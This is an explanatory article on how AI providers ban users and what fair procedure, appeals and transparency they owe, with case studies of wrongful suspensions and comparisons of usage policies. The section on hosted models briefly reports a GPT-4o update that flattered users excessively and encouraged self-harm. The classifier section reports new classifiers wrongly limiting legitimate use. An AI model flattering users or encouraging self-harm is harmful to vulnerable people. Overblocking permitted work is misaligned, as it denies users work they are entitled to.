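# Due process, appeals and transparency when AI providers cut off users

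## What it means for an AI provider to cut someone off

Most people who use an advanced AI model don't have a copy of it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, run their models on their own servers and sell or give away access over the internet. A company that does this is a provider, and it can suspend or end the access it grants. A decision to do so is a termination decision, or cutoff, whether it affects one user, an organisation or everyone who uses a particular model.

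Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to company figures reported by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 in *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026). Bans can stop fraudsters, but they can also lock paying customers out of their work without explanation. Due process is the legal term for fair procedure before or soon after such a loss. Much of the dispute over cutoffs is about how much due process a private company owes its users.

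### Hosted models and downloadable ones

Whether a company can cut anyone off depends on who holds the model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its output. The US telecommunications agency NTIA explained in a 2024 report that some developers keep the weights private and let people use the model only through a website or an API (application programming interface), which lets other software send requests and receive answers. Every request to such a model therefore passes through machines the provider controls. The provider can ban a user by no longer answering requests from that account, or withdraw a model by no longer running it.

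A developer that publishes a model's weights for download "cannot rescind access", in NTIA's words. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, can take the files down, but anyone who already has them can pass them on. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a ChatGPT model, but went back to the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. If OpenAI stopped distributing it, existing copies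 would still work.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists levels of access that range from models nobody outside the company can use, through apps and APIs, to models whose weights, data and code are all public. A cloud company may also host someone else's open-weight model. It can ban its own customers, but they can use the same model elsewhere. Advanced open-weight models trail the best proprietary ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), so banned users with enough hardware or money have a fallback, including those banned for attacks.

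### Accounts, organisations and whole models

An account ban, temporary or permanent, applies to one account, but its user can lose more than access to the service. *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (EconoTimes, November 2026) describes unverified complaints from people who said they had lost $200-a-month subscriptions, along with saved chats and the "memories" that ChatGPT keeps about a user. Because the provider bases the ban on something it believes about this user, the user may well be able to dispute it.

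Cutting off an organisation or a developer affects more people than cutting off an individual. A company that has built a product on a provider's API loses the model that the product runs on, and its staff and customers lose the service, although none of them may have broken any rule. The provider may also have a commercial motive when the customer it is judging is a rival. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) read the rules of 30 AI developers and found that 16 forbade customers to use the models to build a competing service.

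Model withdrawal means switching off a hosted model for everyone. The provider accuses nobody, so there is no charge to rebut and an individual appeal makes little sense. Users who campaigned for OpenAI to keep GPT-4o, in a movement they called Keep4o, wanted consultation and a decent transition rather than a fair hearing. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted their demands into categories, which include a say in whether and how the company replaces a model, continued access to the old version (or release of its weights), and an acknowledgement that the company owes its users something.

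### Why people defend the power and why they fear it

A case from OpenAI illustrates the defence. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (OpenAI, August 2026) describes how the company banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that promoted the "International Burke Institute", a supposed expert community based in Israel. OpenAI found copied and misattributed academic work, an index of national "sovereignty" that flattered Russia, and efforts to hide where the operators were. The campaign seems to have reached few people, but the developer of a downloadable model would have had no accounts to ban and quite possibly would not have known that the campaign existed. Central control also helps when a model is faulty. In the GPT-4o reversal, the provider could change the model for everyone at once because all users shared a single copy.

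People fear that a private company can deny them a widely used tool by mistake, for profit or under pressure. On 5 June 2026, for example, OpenAI admitted that a fault had left some accounts "incorrectly suspended", according to Pingoru's *OpenAI incident* (2026), a copy of the company's status notices. The log in Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026) puts the length of the incident at 2 hours and 42 minutes. OpenAI restored the accounts and emailed the users. These users were lucky that the fault hit many people at once and the company went looking for it, because a mistaken ban on one person does not show up on a status page.

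Pressure to cut users off can come from the state or from a company's wish to protect itself. Klyman notes that China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to act against users who engage in illegal activities, if necessary by ending their service. Klyman also argues that developers decide what counts as acceptable use largely to reduce their own legal, political and reputational risks, and that they write the rules without input from users.

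If a provider published a model's weights, it would lose the power to cut users off from that model, along with the protection this gives against misuse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes the dilemma at the level of whole models: some might enable acute misuse if developers released their weights, while others might concentrate a great deal of power if developers kept them closed. Fair procedure is meant to let providers keep the power to cut users off while limiting how they use it, though it makes them slower to act.

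### The parts of due process

Due process comes from the law on what governments may do to people. In American constitutional law, according to Justia's *Procedural Due Process Civil*, its core is notice and a hearing before an impartial tribunal, and its purpose is to protect people from "mistaken or unjustified" losses. Because it doesn't rule out all losses, a provider can follow due process carefully and still ban a great many accounts.

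In 1975 Henry Friendly, a US appeals judge, drew up a well-known list of due process protections, which Ballotpedia reproduces. It includes the rights to call witnesses, to cross-examine the other side's witnesses and to have a lawyer. People don't need all of these to contest the loss of a chatbot account. A workable list for AI providers is shorter, with six parts.

| Part | What the provider does | What happens without it |
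| --- | --- | --- |
| Known rules | Publishes a usage policy, the list of forbidden uses that its terms of service make binding | Users cannot tell which requests put their account at risk |
| Notice | Tells the user that access has ended or is about to end | The user may take a ban for a technical fault |
| Reasons | Names the rule it applied and the facts it relied on | An appeal is guesswork |
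| A chance to answer | Accepts the user's side of the story and considers it | The provider never learns the context |
| An impartial reviewer | Gives the case to someone with no stake in the first decision | The first decision-maker marks their own work |
| A remedy | Restores the account, the data and any money lost | Winning the appeal changes little |

Notice of a cutoff is easy to confuse with reasons for it. In October 2026, users in Russia complained that Anthropic had blocked their Claude accounts, The Moscow Times reported in *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026). One user had paid $200 a month for more than a year. The company's letters gave users notice and cited suspicious signals of a rule violation, but it is hard to see how users could have rebutted signals that the company did not describe.

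Telling people the case against them and letting them answer it serves two purposes. In a 1951 opinion quoted in *Procedural Due Process of Law, Civil*, US Supreme Court Justice Felix Frankfurter called this the best known way both to get at the truth and to make people feel that justice has been done. Getting at the truth is partly in a provider's own interest, since it gains nothing by banning good customers. The feeling that justice has been done matters most when the user loses.

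### A duty for governments, a standard for companies

The classic American due process case, *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), closely resembles a dispute over an account ban. People on welfare in New York City complained that officials had stopped their payments, or were about to, without prior notice or a hearing. The Supreme Court held that cutting off the aid without first holding a hearing violated due process (extract in Open Casebook). That constitutional requirement applies to governments, not to private companies such as OpenAI.

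The US Constitution mostly restrains governments, not private parties, a principle lawyers call the state action doctrine. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), a private organisation that ran Manhattan's public-access television channels had suspended two people from all its services and facilities. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* recounts that they sued, arguing that it had punished them for the content of their film. An appeals court sided with them because it considered the channels a public forum. The Supreme Court, "sharply divided" in the words of MTSU's *Manhattan Community Access Corporation v. Halleck*, reversed, holding that the First Amendment did not apply to the operator because it was private. The same doctrine governs due process claims. It has exceptions, such as when a government compels the private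 party to act, and *Lights, Camera, State Action* describes the case law on them as piecemeal.

A banned user generally has no constitutional claim against a provider. Any legal duty the provider owes the user has to come from the contract or from a statute such as the EU's Digital Services Act, which gives some users of online services a right to be told the reasons for a decision and to complain about it. Where neither applies, due process is a standard for judging legitimacy, meaning whether the people under a company's power have good grounds to accept its decisions.

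*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) draws on the psychologist Tom Tyler, who holds that people accept decisions when they have had a voice, when the decision-maker was neutral and treated them with respect, and when they can follow the explanation. The paper adds that reviewers need guaranteed access to the information behind the decision and a duty to respond to substantial points, and that there should be a public register of appeals and their outcomes. Otherwise, it warns, people will learn from appeals that the process is just for show. That seems right, but under a voluntary standard a provider can build the appeal form and leave out the rest.

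### Errors and arbitrary decisions

A cutoff can be wrong in two ways. The first is an erroneous cutoff, where the provider has a reasonable rule but gets the facts wrong. For example, it might mistake a security researcher for a criminal hacker, or a software fault might suspend people who did nothing wrong. A false positive is a legitimate account that a provider wrongly flags as abusive.

A cutoff can be arbitrary even when the provider has every fact right. The provider may have no published rule that covers those facts, may enforce the rule against one user and ignore it for another, or may use the rule as a pretext for getting rid of a competitor. The Heritage Foundation's guide to the Constitution describes due process as a guarantee that government acts "according to law and not arbitrary diktat", and a factually accurate ban can still violate the second half of that idea.

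One dispute shows why the distinction matters. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reports that in October 2026 users complained that Anthropic had blocked their Claude accounts after they verified their identity with Russian documents. One of them was a paying subscriber in New Zealand, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026). Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the reason. If the rule was about where people live, and the company treated a Russian passport as proof of living in Russia, then the New Zealand ban was an error that a utility bill should fix. If the company had instead decided to exclude Russian citizens wherever they live and had not published the rule, then the ban was arbitrary and proof of address would not help. The subscriber cannot know which argument to make without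 being given reasons for the ban.

The remedies for errors are better detection, a human check before the ban, and a quick appeal that can consider new facts. The remedies for arbitrary decisions are published rules, stated reasons that hold the provider to those rules, and a reviewer who does not work for the company. An internal appeal helps much less with arbitrary decisions, because the internal reviewer normally checks whether staff applied the company's rule correctly, while the user is objecting to the rule itself or its selective use.

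Published figures have a similar limitation. Anthropic (2025) began releasing counts of banned accounts, appeals and overturned bans in February of that year. Readers can use such counts to calculate an overturn rate, the share of appeals that end in the user's favour. This rate captures only the mistakes that the company admits, so a provider could ban its rivals arbitrarily and still have an overturn rate of zero.

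The line between accidental and deliberate cutoffs is not always clear. If a provider learns that its detection software keeps wrongly flagging one group of users and leaves it running anyway, the wrongful cutoffs that follow are not entirely accidental.

### One user, from flag to final review

Imagine a nurse, Marta, who pays for a chatbot and uses it to draft patient leaflets. When she signed up, she accepted terms of service that bind her to a usage policy, which forbids asking for help with poisoning. One evening she asks which common medicines kill in combination, and at what dose.

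Software scans the exchange for abuse, which it has learned to recognise from examples labelled by people or other models. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey of the field, treats this labelling as a separate stage before detection, review and auditing. Marta's question scores above a threshold, so the software flags her account. Depending on the provider, a person might then read the exchange. The provider suspends the account.

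Marta finds out from an email, or when she fails to log in to the account that holds her drafts. If the email includes a proper statement of reasons, with the rule, the facts and how to contest the decision, she can reply that she is a nurse and attach the leaflet. If it mentions only a policy violation, she has to guess which of several hundred conversations led to the decision.

Marta's appeal goes to a reviewer inside the company. A language model may handle the first steps. The survey describes systems that collect the user's explanation in conversation and summarise it for a human. This saves time, but a reviewer who reads only the summary depends on its accuracy. The reviewer should see the original exchange and should not be the person who approved the suspension. If Marta persuades the reviewer, the provider restores her account and drafts and refunds the weeks she paid for but could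 not use. If the reviewer rejects the appeal or never answers it, Marta has no further appeal within the company.

Marta's remaining option is external review by a court, dispute body or board that the provider does not run. This would be the first time someone who does not work for the provider considered her case. She may not be able to get such a review, depending on where she lives, what kind of service she was using and what she agreed to when she signed up. A court would ask whether the provider broke the law or its contract with her, which is a narrower question than whether she was trying to poison anyone. A dispute body might look at the exchange and the leaflet afresh.

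## How accounts are flagged and why mistakes happen

Marta's imaginary ban began when software scanned one of her conversations. Real providers also flag accounts for reasons unrelated to what the user typed, such as the country they log in from or their account's resemblance to others. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published an outline of how they look for abuse. The outlines omit the thresholds, which would help people evade detection, and are vague about how often a person checks a ban before it takes effect.

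### What sets off a flag

The main tool is the classifier, a program that sorts text or images into categories, in this case permitted and forbidden. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that are themselves Claude models, instructed or further trained to spot a particular kind of violation. Several can run on a conversation at once. When one detects what looks like an attempt to make spam or malware, Anthropic's system can add instructions that steer Claude's reply or, in a few cases, stop the reply altogether. Neither response closes the user's account, but Anthropic also looks for patterns of violations, and those can lead to a warning or a ban.

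OpenAI describes its own system most fully in its 2024 transparency report under the EU's Digital Services Act. OpenAI says it used a specially trained version of its Moderation API, which scores text and images for harassment, self-harm, violence and similar categories. It ran this on shared ChatGPT conversations and on GPTs, the customised chatbots that users build, among other places. OpenAI's *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti*, a page updated in July 2026, also mentions blocklists and reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

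New classifiers can be especially error-prone. In June 2026 an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers on its Claude Fable 5 model. Those classifiers limited what people could do with the model rather than banning them, but a ban that relies on a new classifier is likely to have the same problem.

Providers use hash matching to detect images of child sexual abuse. Software computes a short digital fingerprint, or hash, of each uploaded image, and the provider compares it with a database of hashes from known abuse images. A match requires little interpretation because someone has already identified the image, but finding new images requires a classifier. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic made 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such material.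 Hash matching produced 12,614 of them and the classifier for new images 2,018. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports for the same six months. According to OpenAI's report for 2024, a human moderator reviewed images its classifiers flagged before the company decided whether they were illegal.

Other signals include an account's location, sign-up and activity. Anthropic can ban people because of where they are under its Supported Region Policy. OpenAI's rules also allow it to block or suspend accounts used from unsupported countries, according to VPNLab.io's *ChatGPT deactivates accounts without warning, even Pro* (2026). *Building safeguards for Claude* mentions defences against fraudulent sign-ups and a search for unusual spikes in activity, but does not specify which payment details or login patterns count as suspicious. Such signals can lead to mistakes because someone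 who travels, pays with a relative's card or comes back after a year away can look like a thief with a stolen password.

Providers also look for accounts that work together. The News International's *Openai bans China-linked accounts over fake electricity bill outrage* (2026) reports that in June 2026 OpenAI banned two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that it believed people were operating from China. One cluster produced comments and comic strips that blamed AI data centres for higher electricity bills. Many people sincerely hold that opinion, so a classifier checking a single comic strip would have had little reason to flag it. OpenAI's grounds for the ban were that the accounts formed a covert campaign.

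Anthropic has a method, called hierarchical summarisation, for finding abuse that is spread over many conversations. Software summarises each interaction, then analyses the summaries together to show how an account has been used overall. The company has used it to monitor possible hacking and "computer use", a feature that lets Claude operate a computer. Looking for links and patterns can lead to mistakes because colleagues and families also share networks, devices and payment cards.

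Other people can also report a user. OpenAI has a web form and buttons for this, and Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes user reports and the company's own detection as the two pillars of its enforcement in Europe. Reports matter less for chatbots than for social media, since nobody else normally sees a private chat. They are most useful for things that users share, such as a GPT in OpenAI's public store.

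### Who decides on the ban

At both companies, software does most of the detecting. It is harder to tell who does the banning.

At OpenAI in 2024, human agents "typically" reviewed the individual violations that could lead to someone losing an account. An automated system then counted each account's violations and sent warnings that the user might lose access. After repeated misuse, OpenAI could disable one service or terminate the whole account. For the worst violations, such as uploading child abuse images, it could terminate the account without waiting for repeats. The wording on the 2026 page is weaker (OpenAI's team "may review flagged content"), but that doesn't prove that reviewers now do less.

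Anthropic says it uses both automated systems and human review. Its older page *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* describes rules and thresholds that triggered automated actions, while people audited the system and decided borderline cases. For computer use, Anthropic wrote on its Alignment Science Blog that it reviews users flagged through its summaries and acts if it confirms a violation. Anthropic's 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026 come to about 63,000 a day, so software alone probably decided most of them.

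When a criminal opens 50,000 accounts with a script, a provider can reasonably ban them together without reading each chat. But a real customer's account can end up in the same batch.

### Why an accurate detector still flags many innocent people

Even a very good detector makes many mistakes when most of the accounts it checks are innocent. The following example uses invented numbers and is not an estimate for any company.

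Suppose a provider has 100 million accounts, of which 1 million are abusive. Its detector catches 99% of the abusive accounts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the 99 million legitimate ones.

- Correct flags: 99% of 1 million is 990,000.
- Wrong flags: 0.5% of 99 million is 495,000.
- Share of flags that are wrong: 495,000 out of 1,485,000, or one third.

A company could truthfully say that its detector is right about more than 99% of accounts even if a third of the people it banned were innocent. The share of flags that are wrong depends on the base rate, the share of all accounts that are abusive. With the same detector, about five flags in six would be wrong if 0.1% of accounts were abusive, but fewer than one in twenty would be wrong if 10% were. A detector that works well on large numbers of scripted sign-ups can therefore do badly on long-standing paying customers, few of whom are abusive.

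Now suppose the provider checks every flagged account a second time before banning anyone. The second check confirms 95% of the correct flags but only 10% of the wrong ones.

| | Ban on the first flag | Ban only after a second check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abusive accounts banned | 990,000 | 940,500 |
| Legitimate accounts banned | 495,000 | 49,500 |
| Share of bans that are wrong | 33% | 5% |
| Abusive accounts that keep access | 10,000 | 59,500 |

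The second check saves 445,500 legitimate accounts and lets 49,500 more abusive ones through, a ratio of nine to one. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the abusive accounts are doing. It obviously is for spam, but it might not be when someone is trying to make a biological weapon, and a provider could then reasonably suspend first and check afterwards.

A company with 100 million accounts can probably also afford the check. At five minutes per account, 1,485,000 reviews take about 124,000 hours, or a year's work for fewer than 80 full-time people.

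However, the second check has to make different mistakes from the first. A reviewer who sees only the score that triggered the flag, or a summary written by the same model, will tend to agree with the flag. Suppose the reviewer confirms 80% of the mistaken flags instead of 10%. Then 396,000 legitimate users still lose their accounts, and about 30% of bans are wrong, which is hardly better than with no review.

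Counting repeat violations can fail in the same way. A security researcher may ask hundreds of similar questions, and a classifier that misclassifies one will probably misclassify the others. Twenty violations then look like strong evidence, although they all result from the same mistake. OpenAI's manual review of individual violations could catch this, but only if the reviewers understand the researcher's work.

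Outsiders can't do this calculation with real numbers for OpenAI's bans. The company's 2024 report contains no error rate for account terminations. In the section on accuracy and error rates, OpenAI describes how it trains its reviewers and says that a new moderation model scored 42% better on an internal test of how well it catches bad content while avoiding flagging harmless content.

### Mistakes the companies corrected

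On 17 April 2026, Anthropic suspended more than 60 Claude accounts at Belo, an Argentine financial technology company. "We simply got an email, and that was it, goodbye Claude," said its chief technology officer, Pato Molina, according to Business Today's *“Never put all your eggs in one basket,” fintech CTO warns* (2026). Index.vn reports that Molina posted screenshots of the email, in which Anthropic's security team wrote, without naming the rule, that it had detected signals of a breach of its terms.

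Anthropic restored access after about 15 hours. Index.vn reports that the company apologised briefly and called the detection a false positive. NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning* also uses the phrase "false positive", without attributing it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) says nobody knows whether Anthropic found the mistake itself or acted because of the bad publicity.

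The signals are still unknown. An entry in an OECD database of AI incidents, *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026), attributes the suspensions to a malfunction in automated enforcement. But the entry's text is AI-generated, and its argument rests on Anthropic having restored the accounts. The restoration is good evidence that there was a mistake, but it doesn't do much to show whose mistake it was or what kind.

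OpenAI's mass suspension of 5 June 2026 is better documented because the company posted updates on its status page, though it gave no cause beyond "an issue" and did not say how many users were affected. According to Pingoru's time-stamped copy of the page, OpenAI began investigating at 13:26 UTC and marked the incident resolved at 16:09. It then reopened the incident, and at 21:19 it was still finding more users whose accounts it had wrongly suspended. It closed the incident for good at 06:16 the next morning, after 16 hours and 50 minutes. Some of the work was on lost subscriptions and credits, which did not come back automatically with the accounts. Pulsetic gives a duration of 2 hours and 42 minutes, which seems to stop at the first "resolved".

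Three weeks later OpenAI made a milder mistake. It admitted that its abuse and fraud prevention systems had wrongly limited how much some people could use Codex, its coding tool. The incident lasted from 26 to 29 June, according to Pulsetic's *OpenAI Status · History · Incident #4954* (2026). As far as the notices show, nobody lost an account through this fault, but it came from the kind of system that also helps decide on bans.

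On 28 November 2026, a developer called Noah posted a screenshot showing that Google had disabled his account. He said it happened while he was trying to pass an identity check for Antigravity, Google's AI coding app. Sharma (2026) reports in *A Google account ban just went viral* that millions of people saw the post and that Google restored the account within a day. Google called the suspension "a mistake on our part" and blamed automated systems that look for hijacked accounts, not his use of AI.

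*Google Admits Viral Account Ban Was a Mistake* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google told Noah he seemed to have created or used the account alongside several others to break its policies, and that a bot might have created it. Noah attributed the ban to activating a trial after leaving the account unused for a long time. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, confirmed that "automated account security signals" were responsible, according to IANS's *Account disabling was mistake, not linked to Gemini and Antigravity* (2026). A fraud detector can reasonably flag a dormant account that suddenly claims a free trial, but someone using an old spare account to try a new product would produce the same pattern.

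### Complaints that remain unverified

Many more users say providers banned them by mistake. Some are surely right, but a fraudster would make much the same claim, and outsiders can't see the evidence.

On 7 November 2026, people reported that OpenAI had deactivated their ChatGPT accounts without emailing them, and one said they had used their Pro account for five years, according to EconoTimes. VPNLab.io reported that the Chinese technology site ITHome first collected the complaints, and that by 8 November OpenAI had not explained the closures or said how many there were. One user guessed that the cause was their VPN, a service that makes a login appear to come from another country. The closures could have been a fault, a deliberate sweep of accounts used from forbidden locations, or both.

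Complaints from late June have somewhat more support. In *Pro 20x Account Deactivated Due to Potential Guardrail False Positives*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, several users reported losing their accounts around 25 June. Some said OpenAI had already approved them for a programme that gives security specialists wider access. A staff member replied that the team was investigating the bans. One user later quoted an email in which OpenAI admitted it had "incorrectly deactivated" their account. If the quotation is accurate, it confirms one mistake but doesn't establish the larger number that others in the thread inferred from it.

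Users in the thread also connected the bans to the Codex fault or to billing problems. OpenAI's *Small Number of Users Have Incorrectly Cancelled Subscription* (2026) describes a billing error that week, on 25 and 26 June. But a cancelled subscription is not a ban, and OpenAI's notices don't link the incidents.

Even when a company has admitted a mass error, it can be hard to tell which bans the error caused. Madbaron (2026) wrote in *Banned for no reason, terrible support* that their ban was part of OpenAI's early June suspensions. A support agent replied that the ban had come a day before the mass suspension and that specialists had reviewed the case by hand. Another user, Kanon0917, wrote in *Account Suspension Appeal* that they were banned at 17:53 UTC on 5 June, after OpenAI first declared the incident resolved but before it found more affected users. That timing is consistent with the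 error, but also with an ordinary ban that happened on the same afternoon.

### How one flag can take down much more than one account

Linking accounts helps a provider stop a criminal who has fifty of them, but a single mistake can then affect unrelated people and services.

The suspension at Belo stopped the work of about 60 employees, who relied on Claude's connections to other software and on their saved conversations. Anthropic has not said whether one person's activity triggered the suspension. If a provider suspended a whole company whenever it flagged one employee, a firm with 60 innocent employees would have about a 26% chance of being suspended by mistake. This assumes the 0.5% rate of wrong flags from the example above and that the mistakes are independent.

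*Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, an unverified account by Alpinisme from April 2026, describes a similar case in which about 70 people at an agricultural technology company woke up to suspension emails. Each email was addressed to an individual, so the writer searched their own recent chats for the cause before learning from colleagues that everyone had received one. The company also paid separately for API access, which kept working, and Anthropic sent a renewal bill for it. The administrators could not view the bill or the company's usage because Anthropic had banned the email addresses they used to log in.

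Losing a Google account can do more damage because the same login opens many other services. A user whom Anthropic bans from Claude loses an AI tool and the work stored in it, while a user locked out of Google can lose their email, photos and files, along with the usual way to reset passwords on other websites. Noah was fortunate that his was a secondary account. That same weekend another developer, Ed Andersen, complained that a problem paying for fried chicken with his phone had frozen his Google Payments account, stopping his advertising income and YouTube earnings. Andersen didn't say he had lost his whole Google account, although people who shared the story often assumed so.

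Google responded by changing Antigravity's terms. People who break the app's rules will now lose access only to the app, not to the rest of their Google account, according to *Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy* (Sharma, 2026). This limit is sensible, but it would not have helped Noah, whom Google never accused of breaking Antigravity's rules. The system that locked him out looks for hijacked and fake accounts, and it can still disable an entire Google account. For those cases, Google has promised fewer false positives and wider use of text-message verification, so more people can unlock their accounts themselves.

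## Published rules and the space they leave for discretion

Published rules can tell users in advance what they could lose by breaking them. Google, for example, promised that people who break Antigravity's rules would lose access only to Antigravity. After a ban, such rules also help a reviewer decide whether the provider was right. For both purposes, a rule must make clear what conduct the provider forbids, how sure the provider must be that it happened, and what the penalty is.

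Suppose a provider bans users the second time a reviewer confirms that they used its model to write phishing emails. Users know what to avoid, and someone hearing an appeal can check whether the emails were phishing and whether there were two incidents. If the rule instead lets the provider ban anyone it considers harmful, the person hearing the appeal can check only whether the provider considered the user harmful.

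### Detailed offences, open-ended penalties

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* describes offences in detail, with examples in each of its sections on weapons, fraud, surveillance, children's safety and many other subjects. For instance, users may not use Claude to make a pathogen resistant to treatment, forge an ID or have an erotic chat.

Two clauses are much broader. One covers violations of "any other applicable laws or regulations" where the user lives, and the other covers behaviour that circumvents the "guardrails or terms of other platforms or services". A user who has Claude collect prices from a website whose terms forbid automated collection may therefore also have broken Anthropic's rules.

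Even the specific clauses need interpretation. The policy forbids promoting or facilitating suicide and gives "soliciting methods" as an example. Marta, the imaginary nurse who asked which medicines kill in combination, was literally soliciting methods, although she wanted to prevent accidental poisonings. A reviewer who looked only at the wording would uphold her ban.

The policy is vaguest about penalties. One sentence, which begins "If we suspect that you may have violated our Usage Policy", covers every offence and lists what Anthropic may do: warn the user, slow down or limit their use, or suspend or end their access. The penalties get steadily harsher, but Anthropic does not match them to offences or commit to starting with a warning. The same range applies to violations involving erotic chat and those involving pathogens. Anthropic surely treats these differently in practice, but the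 policy doesn't explain how.

The word "suspect" also sets a very low standard of proof. If a banned user proves their innocence, they show that Anthropic's suspicion was mistaken, but Anthropic's own rules still entitled it to act on that suspicion. The company might restore the account because that is fair or because it wants the customer back.

Anthropic uses different standards elsewhere. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) allows the company to act if it "learn[s]" that a user has violated its policies. *Identity verification on Claude*, an Anthropic help page, lists "repeated violations" among the reasons for a ban. A user could cite the help page to argue that one borderline chat isn't enough for a ban, and Anthropic could cite the usage policy in response.

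Anthropic accepts in its policy that running into one of its automatic blocks "does not by itself indicate a violation". A user banned only because of a series of blocked requests could quote that sentence in an appeal.

Providers have good reasons to keep some discretion. Under a fixed sequence of warnings, someone designing a weapon would only be warned the first time. But a sequence can have exceptions, as OpenAI's did in 2024 for the worst violations. A provider could state the sequence and its exceptions in two sentences of its usage policy.

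### Other providers' rules

In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI (which makes the chatbot Grok) and the Chinese company DeepSeek as they stood in November 2025. They listed every clause in Anthropic's terms, which were the longest, looked for each one in the other companies' terms, and added any clauses that Anthropic's lacked. They then sorted the clauses into 15 broad categories.

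| Provider | Categories covered | Categories missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 15 | None |
| OpenAI | 13 | Critical infrastructure, sexually explicit content |
| Google | 10 | Critical infrastructure, computer systems, weapons, privacy, policing and surveillance |
| DeepSeek | 8 | Critical infrastructure, weapons, misinformation, elections, policing and surveillance, fraud, high-risk uses |
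| xAI | 7 | Critical infrastructure, computer systems, weapons, harmful content such as bullying, misinformation, elections, policing and surveillance, sexually explicit content |

Anthropic's perfect score is partly a result of the method, since the categories came from Anthropic's and OpenAI's headings. A missing category also doesn't mean a company permits the activity. All five companies forbid illegal activity, which covers much weapons work, and Google prohibits tracking people without their consent, even though the comparison doesn't count its policy as covering surveillance.

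The count also doesn't measure how much a user could learn from the rules. Google's rules cover ten categories but have only a few specific clauses in each. Davidson and colleagues had trouble finding Google's terms because the company had a general policy for generative AI instead of one for its Gemini models, and other relevant terms were elsewhere.

In an older and larger survey, Klyman went through the policies of 30 developers line by line in early 2024 and found 127 distinct restrictions. Anthropic had 69 of them, OpenAI 46 and a smaller company called Writer 14. Restrictions on misinformation and harassment were the most common, each appearing in 26 policies, while only seven policies named weapons. Klyman treated restrictions as the same only where their wording was nearly identical, which probably explains why just 21 of the 30 developers seemed to prohibit harm to children, when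 all five providers in the later comparison did.

Both surveys are mainly about what users may not do. A long list of offences does little to protect a user if another clause lets the provider end the contract anyway. *Chat Ts&Cs* (Michels, Millard and abou Farhat, 2026) therefore covers termination clauses as well as usage policies. It examines 20 standard chatbot contracts from 13 American, European and Chinese providers, for both consumers and businesses in the UK and Europe, and compares them with English and EU law.

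*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that the terms of popular AI systems let providers close researchers' accounts without giving a reason or offering an appeal. Under such terms, a provider can ban a user who has followed every published rule, and a reviewer who applies the contract has to uphold the ban.

A provider can also publish a rule and not enforce it. xAI said it would suspend people who used Grok to make sexualised images of women and children. Davidson and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that users had made at least 20,000 such images since 25 December, and that little had been done to stop them. The people in the pictures suffered most, but lax enforcement also makes the eventual bans arbitrary, since the few users who lose their accounts can fairly ask why thousands of others kept theirs.

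OpenAI's service terms on health are a milder example. They describe ChatGPT as not intended to diagnose or treat any health condition. In January 2026 the company launched ChatGPT Health and announced that more than 230 million people a week were asking health and wellness questions. Most of those questions may comply with the terms, but users could hardly tell from OpenAI's advertising which ones don't.

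The law does little to close this gap between rules and practice. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose their usage policies to regulators and to companies that build on the models but, as Klyman pointed out, it doesn't require the developers to enforce those policies.

### A ban on cruelty to Claude

On 8 October 2026 Anthropic added "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models" to its list of offences. According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), the change took effect on 12 November, so users had five weeks' notice. Kimmins reports in *AI Giant Bans Users Who Bully Its Chatbot* (2026) that the company made the change because it is "highly uncertain" whether Claude has moral status, meaning whether people's treatment of Claude matters for Claude's own sake.

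According to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026), Anthropic said the rule was for "extreme cases" in which users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose". It doesn't apply to ordinary frustration, dark themes in fiction or research on models.

Those limits are all in the announcement, not in the usage policy, which has only the one line. If a novelist spends weeks writing scenes in which a character torments Claude, the exceptions in the announcement cover this. A reviewer who had only the policy would have to decide whether the cruelty was "needless", which depends on a purpose that the transcript may not show. Anthropic could fix this by copying the exceptions into the policy.

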